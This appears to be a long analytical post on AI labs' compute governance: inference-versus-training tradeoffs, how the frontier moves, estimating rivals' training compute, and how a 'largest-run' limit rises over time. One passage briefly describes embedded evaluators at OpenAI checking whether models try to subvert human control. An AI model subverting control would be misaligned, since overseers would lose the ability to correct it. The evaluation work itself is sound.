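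Inference compute can replace training compute only up to a point. MIRI found that performance stopped improving beyond a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training compute scored higher at any inference budget. The best possible result therefore still takes both a large training run and heavy inference. Larger models also gained more from each extra token on hard, long tasks, while smaller ones gained more on easy tasks, so the exchange rate between training and inference compute is probably worse than 1.4 on the kind of task that makes an impressive demonstration.

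Whether it is worth using more inference compute to make up for less training compute depends on how many tasks the model will do, because a lab trains the model once but runs inference for every task. Suppose lab A trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and uses 10¹⁷ FLOP per task. Lab B trains with 10²⁵ FLOP and needs 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per task for the same results. B saves 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on training, enough to cover its extra inference for about 37 million tasks. A popular product soon reaches that number. A demonstration may involve a hundred tasks, or one, so a lab that wants to impress people without a record training run has a good reason to rely on inference.

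### o3 and the price of a score

The best-known early demonstration of this kind came in December 2024, when OpenAI showed an unreleased version of its reasoning model o3. The test was ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that connects them, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-4o had scored about 5%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two results for o3 on 100 puzzles that OpenAI had not seen:

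| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens for all 100 puzzles | 33 million | 5.7 billion |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Cost per puzzle | about $20 | about $3,500 at the same price per token |

OpenAI asked the foundation not to publish the cost of the high-compute result, so the last figure is the low-compute cost multiplied by 172. The foundation's later estimates ranged from about $4,500 to $30,000 per puzzle. The extra compute raised OpenAI's score by 12 percentage points, or about five points for each tenfold increase in compute.

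o3 used a lot of compute for grid puzzles, but very little compared with a training run. If we assume o3 had 100 billion active parameters, generating 5.7 billion tokens took about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-4's training run used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 17,000 times as much. Adding the compute used for demonstrations to a lab's training total would therefore make almost no difference to the largest-run rule.

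OpenAI never sold access to the version of o3 that produced the December 2024 result. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version, which scored 53% at its medium setting. But the price of a score as high as the December 2024 result fell quickly. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for under $12 a puzzle, which the foundation called a 390-fold improvement in efficiency in one year.

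By 2026, some demanding tests cost little to run even when models could use a lot of inference compute. AISI put the average cost of a run in its cybersecurity tests at about $10, and the maximum below $60, with a limit of 50 million tokens. The security firm Irregular let models work for 1,000 iterations at a time, and its runs cost under $1 on average for easier challenges, up to $20 for most of the others, and close to $100 for a few of the hardest. The expense comes mainly from repeating runs. AISI's set of hacking challenges has 71 tasks, so running each one five times at $10 a run would cost about $3,600 per model.

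### A frontier for every budget

If a model's score depends on the inference budget, "the most capable model" is incomplete without one. With S(M, I) as the score of model M when it has I operations per task, the frontier at that budget is:

F(I) = the highest S(M, I) of any model M

Suppose model A solves 60% of a set of tasks with a million tokens per task and 65% with 100 million, while a newer model, B, solves 50% and 80%. B's developer has advanced the frontier, but a tester who allowed only a million tokens per task would conclude that it hadn't.

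This seems to be a common problem. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually did better than older ones at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. The typical published budgets they used for comparison were much smaller, at 64,000 tokens for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and a million for FrontierMath. AISI's summary of the research points out that a single score hides the choice of how much compute to allow. A lab that tests its own model at a modest budget could honestly but wrongly report that it was behind the frontier. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing all models over the same wide range of budgets, and a lab that wants to show restraint would need to do this too.

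It is hard to know how wide the range should be. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on simulated attacks against a company network and an industrial control system. Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of inference compute and did not plateau, whereas MIRI's data showed a plateau. The difference in tasks may explain this. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a plateau can come from the test itself, such as from a time limit or a cap on turns, rather than from the model.

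In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) suggests another reason why some models level off and others don't. Early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 seem to have stopped improving at about the largest amount of compute per task used in their training. Some newer models keep improving far beyond that amount, which he calls compute extrapolation. He sets the training limit, N, so that tasks that stay within N together account for 99% of training compute, which keeps one unusually long task from distorting the limit. He then asks at what multiple of N a model stops improving, and how steeply it improves before that. If the trend below N predicts a gain of ten points from the next tenfold increase in compute and the model gains five, the slope is 0.5.

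Tillman thinks labs began to master this only in the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where progress is easy to recognise. If he is right, a lab may finish training a model without knowing how capable it is, because nobody has yet run it at 1,000 times N.

### METR's explanation for a missing acceleration

Differences in how well models use extra tokens may also explain why OpenAI's capability scores didn't start rising faster in 2026, when its pretraining loss began to fall faster. The scores showed no break in trend on either the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's own equivalent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes the methods for METR's index in an appendix.

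On 5 December 2026, METR published a research note by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich on the gap between the perplexity of OpenAI's models and their results on capability measures. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), they think that benchmark scores depend on both the base model and how effectively a model uses additional output tokens. Better use of tokens can raise scores while pretraining loss barely changes, and the balance between base-model progress and better token use has varied over time across OpenAI's models. Both indexes let models use tokens flexibly, so their scores reflect both kinds of progress.

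This fits the jump from GPT-4o to o1, which have the same pretraining loss but very different scores. On this account, OpenAI's gains before 2026 came largely from better use of tokens, and later gains came more from better base models. But for the total to keep rising steadily, progress in token use must have slowed at about the time pretraining sped up, and the note offers this only as a possible explanation. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports. Scoring all of OpenAI's models with a small, fixed number of output tokens could test the idea. If the explanation is right, those scores should show a break in early 2026.

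Model size alone probably doesn't determine how well a model uses tokens. Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested a family of open models of different sizes on arithmetic and algorithmic problems. Larger models could solve larger problems, with diminishing returns, but needed about as many tokens as smaller models. All the models had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, which may be why their token use was so similar. The differences METR has in mind would then come mainly from training methods, and training compute would reveal little about them.

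### The Aaronson–Ambainis proof

In 2009, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about polynomials. If it is true, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. In August 2026, four researchers proved this limit for a restricted class of quantum algorithms. On 6 November, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the full conjecture.

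PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how the company found the proof. PSI ran its own research system on its own infrastructure, using instances of a non-public Anthropic model. The system produced a complete proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. PSI then set the system to work on related problems, and the system improved the original result twice while doing so.

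PSI did this without a training run, so the largest-run rule doesn't apply to its work. Anthropic trained the model but didn't find the proof. How to divide the credit depends partly on the role of the harness, the software that gives a model its tasks, tools and memory and coordinates its copies. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he doesn't know what role PSI's harness played compared with the model.

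Two more runs would help to settle whether PSI's system or Anthropic's non-public model made the difference. PSI could try its system with the best public model, and somebody could give Anthropic's model the same problem with ordinary software. If only the first run succeeded, PSI's system made the difference. If only the second succeeded, Anthropic's model did. If both failed, the proof needed the combination.

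The evidence for now is only circumstantial. Aaronson was surprised that the conjecture was not among a large batch of results that OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier, since he assumed the company must have tried it. If OpenAI did try it, its best system had recently failed where PSI's succeeded. That could be because Anthropic's model was better or because PSI's harness was.

### Three dates for the same advance

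One possible answer is that the frontier moved when Anthropic finished training the model. The weights didn't change afterwards, and Anthropic itself could have given the model the same problem. The end of training is also the only possible date that a lab controls through its training decisions, so it suits a test of restraint.

It needs a limit on the inference budget, however. With enough random attempts, even GPT-3.5 would eventually write a correct proof of the conjecture, but nobody would say that GPT-3.5 is capable of proving it. A model is capable of something only if it can do it at a cost somebody could pay, using known methods. If PSI's harness was essential and didn't exist when training ended, part of the advance happened later and belongs to PSI.

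Another answer is that the frontier moved when PSI showed the result. This answer rests on evidence rather than on a guess about what an unreleased model might do. But PSI told Aaronson about the proof several weeks before announcing it and asked him to keep it secret, and the announcement did not change the model's abilities.

A second result from that month shows the problem more clearly. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s and an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. OpenAI released its own proof later that day, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic's result was slightly stronger, but if the publication date decides who leads, Anthropic led on this problem for a few hours and OpenAI then caught up. It is much more likely that both companies already had models that could prove it. Under this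 test, a lab could also count as behind the frontier indefinitely by never giving its best model a hard problem.

The remaining answer is that the frontier moves when a result becomes affordable, though what counts as affordable depends on what the result is worth. This answer has some appeal for o3's puzzles, because nobody would use the model for such work at thousands of dollars a puzzle, and by the end of 2025 a similar score cost about $12 a puzzle. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a forum post, separates using more compute on the same task from using more because the task is larger. A thousand dollars is a lot to spend on a puzzle that a person can solve in minutes, but little for work that would take a researcher a year.

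In a reply to the post, Toby Ord suggested that, for some models at small budgets, the length of task they can complete grows as the fifth power of compute or faster. Doubling the budget would then let a model complete tasks at least 32 times as long. Extra compute helps much less at large budgets, and Ord estimated the slopes by eye from a chart. But if he is even roughly right, a higher cost per task is often a sign that models are doing longer tasks.

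Cost hardly matters for a mathematical proof, because one successful run is enough. Anyone can use the theorem without paying again for PSI's three days of computing. Cost matters much more for cyberattacks, which a criminal would want to repeat against many targets. The date when a capability becomes affordable therefore helps in judging how widely people can use it. It is a poor measure of a lab's restraint, because a capability can become affordable when chips get cheaper, long after the lab made its decision.

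The training date seems the best of the three, as long as people state the inference budget they have in mind. A demonstration then gives the latest date by which the capability must have existed. On that basis, unless the harness contributed a lot, Anthropic's model probably had most of what the proof required before PSI began, and Anthropic would have advanced the frontier without launching anything. Dustin Moskovitz thought he had heard a promise not to meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch, which would not have covered giving a startup private access.

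### Demonstrations that train the next model

A lab might object that a demonstration using heavy inference compute creates no new capability. The weights don't change, so the demonstration only reveals what the model could already do, and the public is better off knowing. This is a good defence of a single demonstration and a reason not to discourage testing with large amounts of compute. A lab that avoided such tests to look restrained would still have the capability but would know less about it.

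MIRI's second concern about inference scaling is that a developer can use it to generate high-quality synthetic data, train a better model on that data, and repeat the process. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters solves a type of problem on one attempt in 100, and each attempt takes 100,000 tokens. Finding one solution takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on average. A lab could collect 100,000 solutions with 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 0.2% of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. The next model trains only on the successes, so it may solve similar problems in a few attempts. With heavy inference, it can then solve problems that the first model couldn't solve even with heavy inference.

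The process works best when a checker can discard wrong answers. With Lean, a lab can be almost certain that every proof it keeps is valid. In fields without a reliable checker, a lab may train a model on its own wrong answers, and more inference produces more of them. A model also learns little from one proof. A lab needs many successes on varied problems, so thousands of ordinary, unannounced results matter more here than a single famous one.

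This reply shows that heavy inference can help create capability, but the new capability arrives when the lab trains the next model. Counting the compute used to generate the data, as the European Commission does, would barely change that model's total. Because PSI published its proof and code, any lab can include them in its next training run, even if it had no part in finding them.

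## Estimating a rival's training compute from outside

A lab that follows the largest-run rule has to know how large the record run was. If the lab set the record itself, it can check its own logs. Otherwise it has to estimate, because AI companies usually keep their training compute secret from competitors. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that even Anthropic doesn't know other developers' training figures. A frontier lab may hear more rumours than an outside analyst, but otherwise has much the same evidence.

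### Chips, tokens and test scores

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how the group fills in missing training compute totals in its database of models. One method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, each chip's top speed and utilisation. Utilisation is the fraction of top speed that the chips achieve, typically 30 to 50% in large runs because chips spend time waiting for data. OpenAI reported that its 2020 image model ImageGPT took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100 chip. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, at 125 trillion operations per second, and 30% utilisation, which gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

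If a developer has published a model's design and the amount of training data, Epoch prefers to count operations with the formula 6 · N · D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which doesn't require a guess about chip utilisation. But the companies behind the leading closed models seldom publish either number, or how many chips they used and for how many days.

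Epoch sometimes estimates a model's undisclosed training compute from its benchmark scores. It takes models whose training compute is known, fits a curve relating compute to score on each benchmark, and reads off the compute that would normally produce the scores of the model in question. This works only if the developer's methods are about as efficient as those behind the comparison models. If they are three times as efficient, the estimate is about three times too high. In effect, the method estimates effective compute, with other labs' methods as the reference. It therefore fails in the case that matters most for the largest-run rule, when a lab reaches the frontier with a modest run. Epoch advises leaving these estimates out of any study of how benchmark scores relate to compute.

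### Working backwards from a price

The price of using a model is also a clue to its size, because a larger model costs more to run. In an invented example, a company charges $5 per million input tokens, and an analyst wants to know how much compute the model took to train.

1. The analyst guesses that the company's gross margin, the share of the price left after the cost of serving the model, is 70%. A million tokens then cost the company $1.50.
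2. At $2 an hour, $1.50 rents an H100 chip for 45 minutes.
3. At 40% of its top BF16 speed, the chip performs about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ operations in that time, or 1.07 × 10¹² per token.
4. At two operations per active parameter, the model has about 530 billion active parameters.
5. The analyst guesses that the company trained it on 60 tokens per active parameter.

With r as the number of tokens per parameter, the training compute is:

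C = 6 · N · (r · N) = 6 · r · N² ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP

Because N is squared, any error in the model's size has a much larger effect on the total:

| Guess | Plausible range | Change in N across the range | Change in C across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | 80% down to 60% | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| Utilisation | 30% to 60% | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| Tokens per parameter | 40 to 120 | none | 3-fold |

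Each of these ranges is modest, but together they multiply to a factor of 48. The model took 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP if every guess is at the low end and 8.2 × 10²⁶ if every guess is at the high end. If the errors are independent, they would partly cancel, and the more likely range is about threefold in either direction. This assumes the analyst has the number format right. If the company serves the model in FP8, the chip does twice as many operations in the same 45 minutes, so the estimate of N doubles and the estimate of C quadruples.

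A model's output speed gives a rough check on its size, because the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token. If a server can read 30 terabytes a second and gives each user 60 tokens a second, it can read at most 500 gigabytes per token, enough for 500 billion parameters at one byte each. But many companies have a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. If each pass yields three tokens, the limit rises to 1.5 trillion parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model on a busy server, different users' tokens need different experts, so the limit applies to the total number of parameters, whereas training compute depends only on the active ones.

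Speed reflects a model's design as well as its size. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a measurement in which the delay before two GPT-5.6 models begin to answer grows with the square of the input's length, while the delay for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 grows almost in proportion to the length. An analyst who assumed the same design for both companies' models would be wrong about at least one company's.

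### How one estimate fell by a factor of four

Vladimir Nesov's estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models shows what happens when a real figure arrives. It is one commentator's guess, and Anthropic has not confirmed any of the numbers in it. Nesov revised it in the thread begun by backslashN, after Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations:

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
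|---|---|---|
| Number format in training | FP8 | BF16 |
| Utilisation | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Chips used for training, in H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Training compute from 6 · N · D | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

He spread the correction over several assumptions, because lowering only the total would have upset his margin estimate. With the tokens per parameter unchanged, a quarter of the compute implies a model half the size. He had chosen the size partly to fit estimates of Anthropic's gross margin, and a smaller model costs less to serve at the same price. To keep the margin where he thought it was, he would have had to cut utilisation to about 30%. In his revised estimate, halving the tokens per parameter accounts for a factor of 2, and a smaller model accounts for another 2.1.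 On the hardware side, half as many chips, each running at half the speed because BF16 is slower, also perform a quarter of the operations in the same time.

The two calculations agree because Nesov chose the numbers to make them agree. He changed five guesses to fit one new fact, and other combinations would fit it equally well. The true total could also be much lower, since Anthropic said that many of its models had used considerably less than 10²⁶. Nesov made the same correction to his forecasts. He had expected a large pretraining run planned for 2027 to take 6 × 10²⁷ FP8 operations, and now guesses 1.5 × 10²⁷ BF16 operations for the run that Anthropic has put off until January.

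Nesov is careful to state his assumptions, so readers can see what changed. If his revised guess is right, his earlier estimate was four times the true figure, and overestimates are the more harmful kind of error. If the Opus 4 run had been the record, a rival that trusted the earlier estimate could have done a run four times as large while believing it had only matched the record.

An error of that size is normal for closed models. Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three labels, each with a 90% interval:

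- "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way.
- "Likely" means within a factor of 10.
- "Speculative" means within a factor of 31.

GPT-4 is in the "speculative" group because Epoch worked from second-hand reports of the chips and the training time. Taken literally, that label means its estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be anything from 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶. The compute estimate may be more accurate than that range suggests, since the label describes the least certain of three entries (compute, parameters and the size of the training data). But people have discussed GPT-4 for years, and for closed frontier models since early 2025, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says only that the available data are limited.

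### What a lab's chips reveal

Outsiders know much more about how many chips a lab has than about what it does with them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the computing capacity that five companies had available at the end of 2025, expressed as a number of H100 chips:

| Lab | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
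| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million |

The evidence behind these figures varies a lot. OpenAI published the electrical power of its data centres, 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch AI used Nvidia's sales to convert this into a number of chips. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported spending came within 6% of the result. For Anthropic, Epoch relied on a leaked memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. For DeepMind, Epoch had to guess the lab's share of Google's chips, and settled on 46%, with a range of 32 to 67%.

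Even so, the widest of these intervals spans less than a factor of three, which is far narrower than the intervals for most training runs. But a lab's capacity only sets a ceiling on the compute it could have used for a run. At 40% utilisation, Anthropic's chips could have performed about 7.3 × 10²⁷ FP8 operations in 90 days, more than 70 times as many as a run of 10²⁶ requires. Nobody could have inferred from the number of chips that most of the next year's Claude models would be trained with less than 10²⁶ operations.

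Most of a lab's computing capacity does not go to its final training runs. OpenAI devoted only about half of its 2025 compute spending to research and development, and final training runs generally take up a minority of that half. Meta had the equivalent of over 700,000 H100s at the end of 2024, but trained Llama 3 405B, its frontier-scale model of that year, on 16,000. It later built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models, yet Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest run it disclosed in 2025, used 32,000. Labs also rent chips. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent SpaceX's entire Colossus 1 data centre, with the equivalent of about 280,000 H100s, so a count based on ownership would credit that capacity to the wrong lab.

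A lab's total computing capacity limits the size of its training runs, so an estimate of it can still rule out some claims. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2023 at around 100,000 H100s. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, they could have performed about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in BF16, so a claim that OpenAI did a 10²⁷-operation run that winter was almost certainly wrong. Capacity is now so much larger than any known run requires that this limit seldom helps determine who holds the record.

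### Disclosures and legal filings

Labs could solve this by publishing their totals, but that would help their competitors. Competitors who know a model's training compute can compare it with the model's abilities to work out how efficient its developer's methods are. They also learn that an approach using less compute exists, which helps them decide where to look. McCandlish said that Anthropic went ahead with disclosure because the issue had become important enough to outweigh the competitive disadvantage.

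Anthropic's disclosure of "under 10²⁶" operations would not help a rival that wanted to obey the largest-run rule, because it gives an upper limit and the rival needs a lower limit. If the record-holder announced that one of its runs had exceeded 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every other lab could train up to that size without breaking the rule, even if the true figure was 5 × 10²⁶. This would also reveal less than an exact total, but a lab has little reason to announce it because doing so makes the lab look inefficient and attracts regulators' attention.

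Companies have to be more forthcoming with investors and courts. SpaceX said in its listing prospectus that its two Colossus sites provide about a gigawatt of computing power. Nvidia said in its annual report that cloud purchases by an "AI research and deployment company", which Epoch AI takes to be OpenAI, had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue. Greg Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. These figures are probably reliable, because misleading investors or a court carries legal penalties. But they cover money, power and chips, which are what investors care about, and don't include the size of any training run.

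The compute allocation figures that Anthropic now publishes could help more. Combining the allocation to training with an estimate of total capacity would narrow the range considerably, but an outsider would still have to guess how many runs shared that allocation.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In 2026, labs also began to let outside evaluators work on their premises. METR's assessment at Anthropic drew on internal training compute data, and according to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment for the work. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

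OpenAI's programme is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations that will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models. None of the four is assigned to measure training compute, although METR may well learn roughly how large that run was.

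Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Sam Altman had promised evaluators employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

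Either company could withhold its training total under these terms, but the largest-run rule doesn't require anyone to publish it. If both companies agreed, METR, which works with Anthropic and OpenAI, could compare one's planned run with the other's largest completed run and report only which was larger. That would reveal very little about either company's methods. None of the assessments announced so far includes such a comparison.

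### Obeying a limit that nobody knows

Until labs have something like that, a lab can follow the rule in good faith only by leaving a margin. The table below shows the chance that a run breaks the true record, given its size relative to the lab's best estimate of the record. It uses Epoch's three intervals and assumes that overestimates and underestimates are equally likely.

| Size of run compared with the estimated record | Estimate good to a factor of 3 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 31 |
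|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One-half | 15% | 31% | 37% |
| One-third | 5% | 22% | 30% |
| One-tenth | under 0.1% | 5% | 14% |

A lab that trains up to its best estimate of the record-holder's compute has an even chance of breaking the rule. The chance is higher if outsiders have overestimated that compute, as they apparently did with Claude's.

The lab needs only one run, by anyone, that it can be confident was larger than its own, so it doesn't have to know who holds the record. If three rivals have each probably done a run that large, it is less likely that all three estimates are too high than that any particular one is, provided the estimates don't share the same faulty assumption. The lab's own largest run also counts, and the lab knows its size exactly, so it can always repeat a run of that size without breaking the rule.

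A lab's motives are a bigger problem than errors in its arithmetic. A lab that wants to do a large run will find higher estimates of its rivals' runs more convincing, and when plausible estimates span a factor of ten or more, it can usually find one high enough to permit the run it already planned. It could guard against this by publishing its estimate and margin before deciding how large its next run will be. Outsiders could then check whether the lab kept to its published figure, even if nobody could check the figure itself.

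The margin makes it harder for a lab to do safety research on models close to the frontier. If methods improve sixfold a year, training at a third of the record sets the lab back by the equivalent of seven months of progress, and training at a tenth sets it back by 15. A lab might accept a seven-month delay, but with a 15-month delay it would have trouble claiming that it was still working near the frontier.

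## A reference point that rises with every larger run

Even if every lab knew the exact size of the largest run so far, a lab that follows the largest-run rule would have a limit that its rivals can raise. Whenever a rival does a bigger run, the lab may do one just as big.

### Four reference points

A limit on training runs needs something to compare them with, and there are four candidates that people easily confuse:

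- The known record is the largest run that outsiders have heard of and can estimate.
- The true record is the largest run that anyone has carried out, including secret ones.
- A fixed number, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, stays the same whatever anyone trains.
- A dated record is the largest run as of some past date, and later runs don't change it.

Suppose that on 1 January the largest run anyone has heard of took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but another lab has secretly finished one of 5 × 10²⁶. In July, a third lab announces a run of 10²⁷. A restrained lab wants to train a model with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the answer depends on the reference point and the month:

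| Reference point | Limit in March (FLOP) | Run allowed in March? | Limit in August (FLOP) | Run allowed in August? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known record | 3 × 10²⁶ | No | 10²⁷ | Yes |
| True record | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | 10²⁷ | Yes |
| Fixed number of 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | No | 10²⁶ | No |
| Known record as of 1 January | 3 × 10²⁶ | No | 3 × 10²⁶ | No |

The true record fits the definition of the frontier best, because the frontier includes unreleased models. But in March only the lab with the secret run knows the true record, so everyone else has to use the known one, which is usually out of date. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the public probably learns of the largest models, but some time after the training run. If record runs grow fivefold a year and the news takes six months to come out, the known record is less than half the true one. A lab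 that follows the known record therefore gets a safety margin automatically, unless outsiders have overestimated the run's compute.

The record as of a set date works like a fixed number once somebody has measured the run, but people can agree on "nothing bigger than today's largest model" even before they know how many operations that model took. *We're Not Ready*, a forum post about pausing AI development, considers a limit of this kind, a US moratorium on runs above the level of the best models of the day until there is a convincing scientific way to bound the risks.

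The four also differ in what happens after a violation. If a lab exceeds a limit set by a fixed number or a dated record, the limit stays the same for other labs. Under the largest-run rule, the violation raises the limit for them too.

### The limit after three years

If the record grows by a factor of g each year, so does the limit:

limit after t years = (record today) × gᵗ

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, and Epoch AI's figure for the largest runs is 4.6-fold. This table uses fivefold annual growth from a record of 10²⁶ FLOP. The last column assumes that methods also improve sixfold a year, and gives the compute the lab would have needed to build the same model with its original methods.

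| Years after adopting the rule | Largest run allowed (FLOP) | Equivalent with the original methods (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 9 × 10²⁸ |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 2.7 × 10³⁰ |

After three years, the lab may train with 125 times as much compute as anyone had used when it adopted the rule. If the record grew fourfold a year, the factor would still be 64. Nobody outside the labs knows whether the record has kept growing this fast since 2025. Most Claude models of 2026 were far below the trend, but Anthropic may not have been setting the records.

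Whether this growth is a fault depends on what worries the lab. A lab that worries about speeding up progress might accept it, since by assumption somebody else did the bigger run first. But a lab may instead think that models beyond some level are too dangerous for anyone to build yet. The largest-run rule sets no fixed limit for that lab, because it allows a run of any size once another lab has done one as large.

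The lab with the largest run also sets the limit, however good or bad its model is. A company with poor methods can do an enormous run and produce a mediocre model, as outsiders suspected of some of the largest runs in 2024 and 2025. Such a run doesn't advance the frontier, but the limit now allows a rival with better methods to use the same amount of compute, and the rival's model probably will advance it. Because the limit is a maximum, a single wasteful run raises it permanently.

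### A record that rises by mistake

The record can climb even if every lab follows the rule. Say that lab A holds the record with a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Lab B relies on an outside estimate that is twice too high, so it trains with 2 × 10²⁶ and believes that it has only matched A. When lab A plans its next model, it relies on an estimate of B's run that is also twice too high, and trains with 4 × 10²⁶. If each estimate is too high by a factor of e, then after n rounds:

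record = 10²⁶ × eⁿ

With e = 2, five rounds raise the record from 10²⁶ to 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Each run sets a new record, even though the lab behind it intended only to match the previous one.

An outsider would have trouble telling this from a deliberate race. Fivefold yearly growth means doubling about every five months. If the labs took turns at that interval, their mistakes alone would produce the industry's actual growth.

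An error of this size is quite possible. Vladimir Nesov's estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models was about four times too high, if his revised figure is right. Underestimates don't cancel out overestimates, because an overestimate raises the record permanently, and the smaller run that follows an underestimate doesn't lower it. If half of all estimates are twice the true figure and the other half are half of it, the record doubles in about half of the rounds. After ten rounds, the most likely increase is 32-fold, the same as after five rounds of overestimates.

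More rivals make this worse if a lab simply takes the highest estimate as the record. If three rivals' runs are equally large and the estimates have independent errors of this kind, the highest estimate is too high 88% of the time.

The reference point stops rising if labs stay below the estimated record by a margin at least as large as the error in the estimate. Labs that never train with more than half the estimated record can tolerate estimates of twice the true figure, but an error like Nesov's would require them to stay below a quarter. Cost also slows the rise. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, a run of 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations costs about $2.2 billion, and no company spends that without a commercial reason, even if an overestimate of the record would permit the run.

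### Whether it is enough not to go first

Defenders of the largest-run rule can reply that the limit is supposed to rise, since the rule only requires that a lab not be the one to raise it. If other companies will do bigger runs anyway, a lab that stayed at 10²⁶ FLOP would not stop the record from rising, and it would eventually have no models on which to do the safety research that justified its working near the frontier. Defenders can also point out that if all labs followed the rule exactly and had accurate figures, no training run would ever exceed today's record.

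The defence works when the leader's plans don't depend on the follower. Suppose instead that they do, and that two labs train in turn. Lab A ignores the rule, and lab B obeys it. A holds the record at 10²⁶ FLOP. Six months later B matches it, and six months after that A doubles it. If this continues for three years, A reaches 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP without B ever setting a record.

If A would have doubled its runs every year anyway, B made no difference to the record. But perhaps A did so because B's latest model was taking its customers, and without a rival it would have waited two years between records. Then the record after three years would have been only 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and B's presence made it four times as large. B's training runs are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from its compliance with the rule which case is real.

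Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's situation is like the second case because its "Race to the Top" strategy makes others race on capability as well as on safety. But nobody has shown how much later any company's largest run would have come without Anthropic. The effect of one follower is probably largest when there are only two serious competitors. With five, the leader would face much the same pressure if one dropped out, though each of the five could make this argument about itself.

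The pressure also probably does not come from the size of B's training runs. Customers leave A because B's product is good or cheap. If B had built the same product with better methods and half the compute, A would have had the same reason to hurry.

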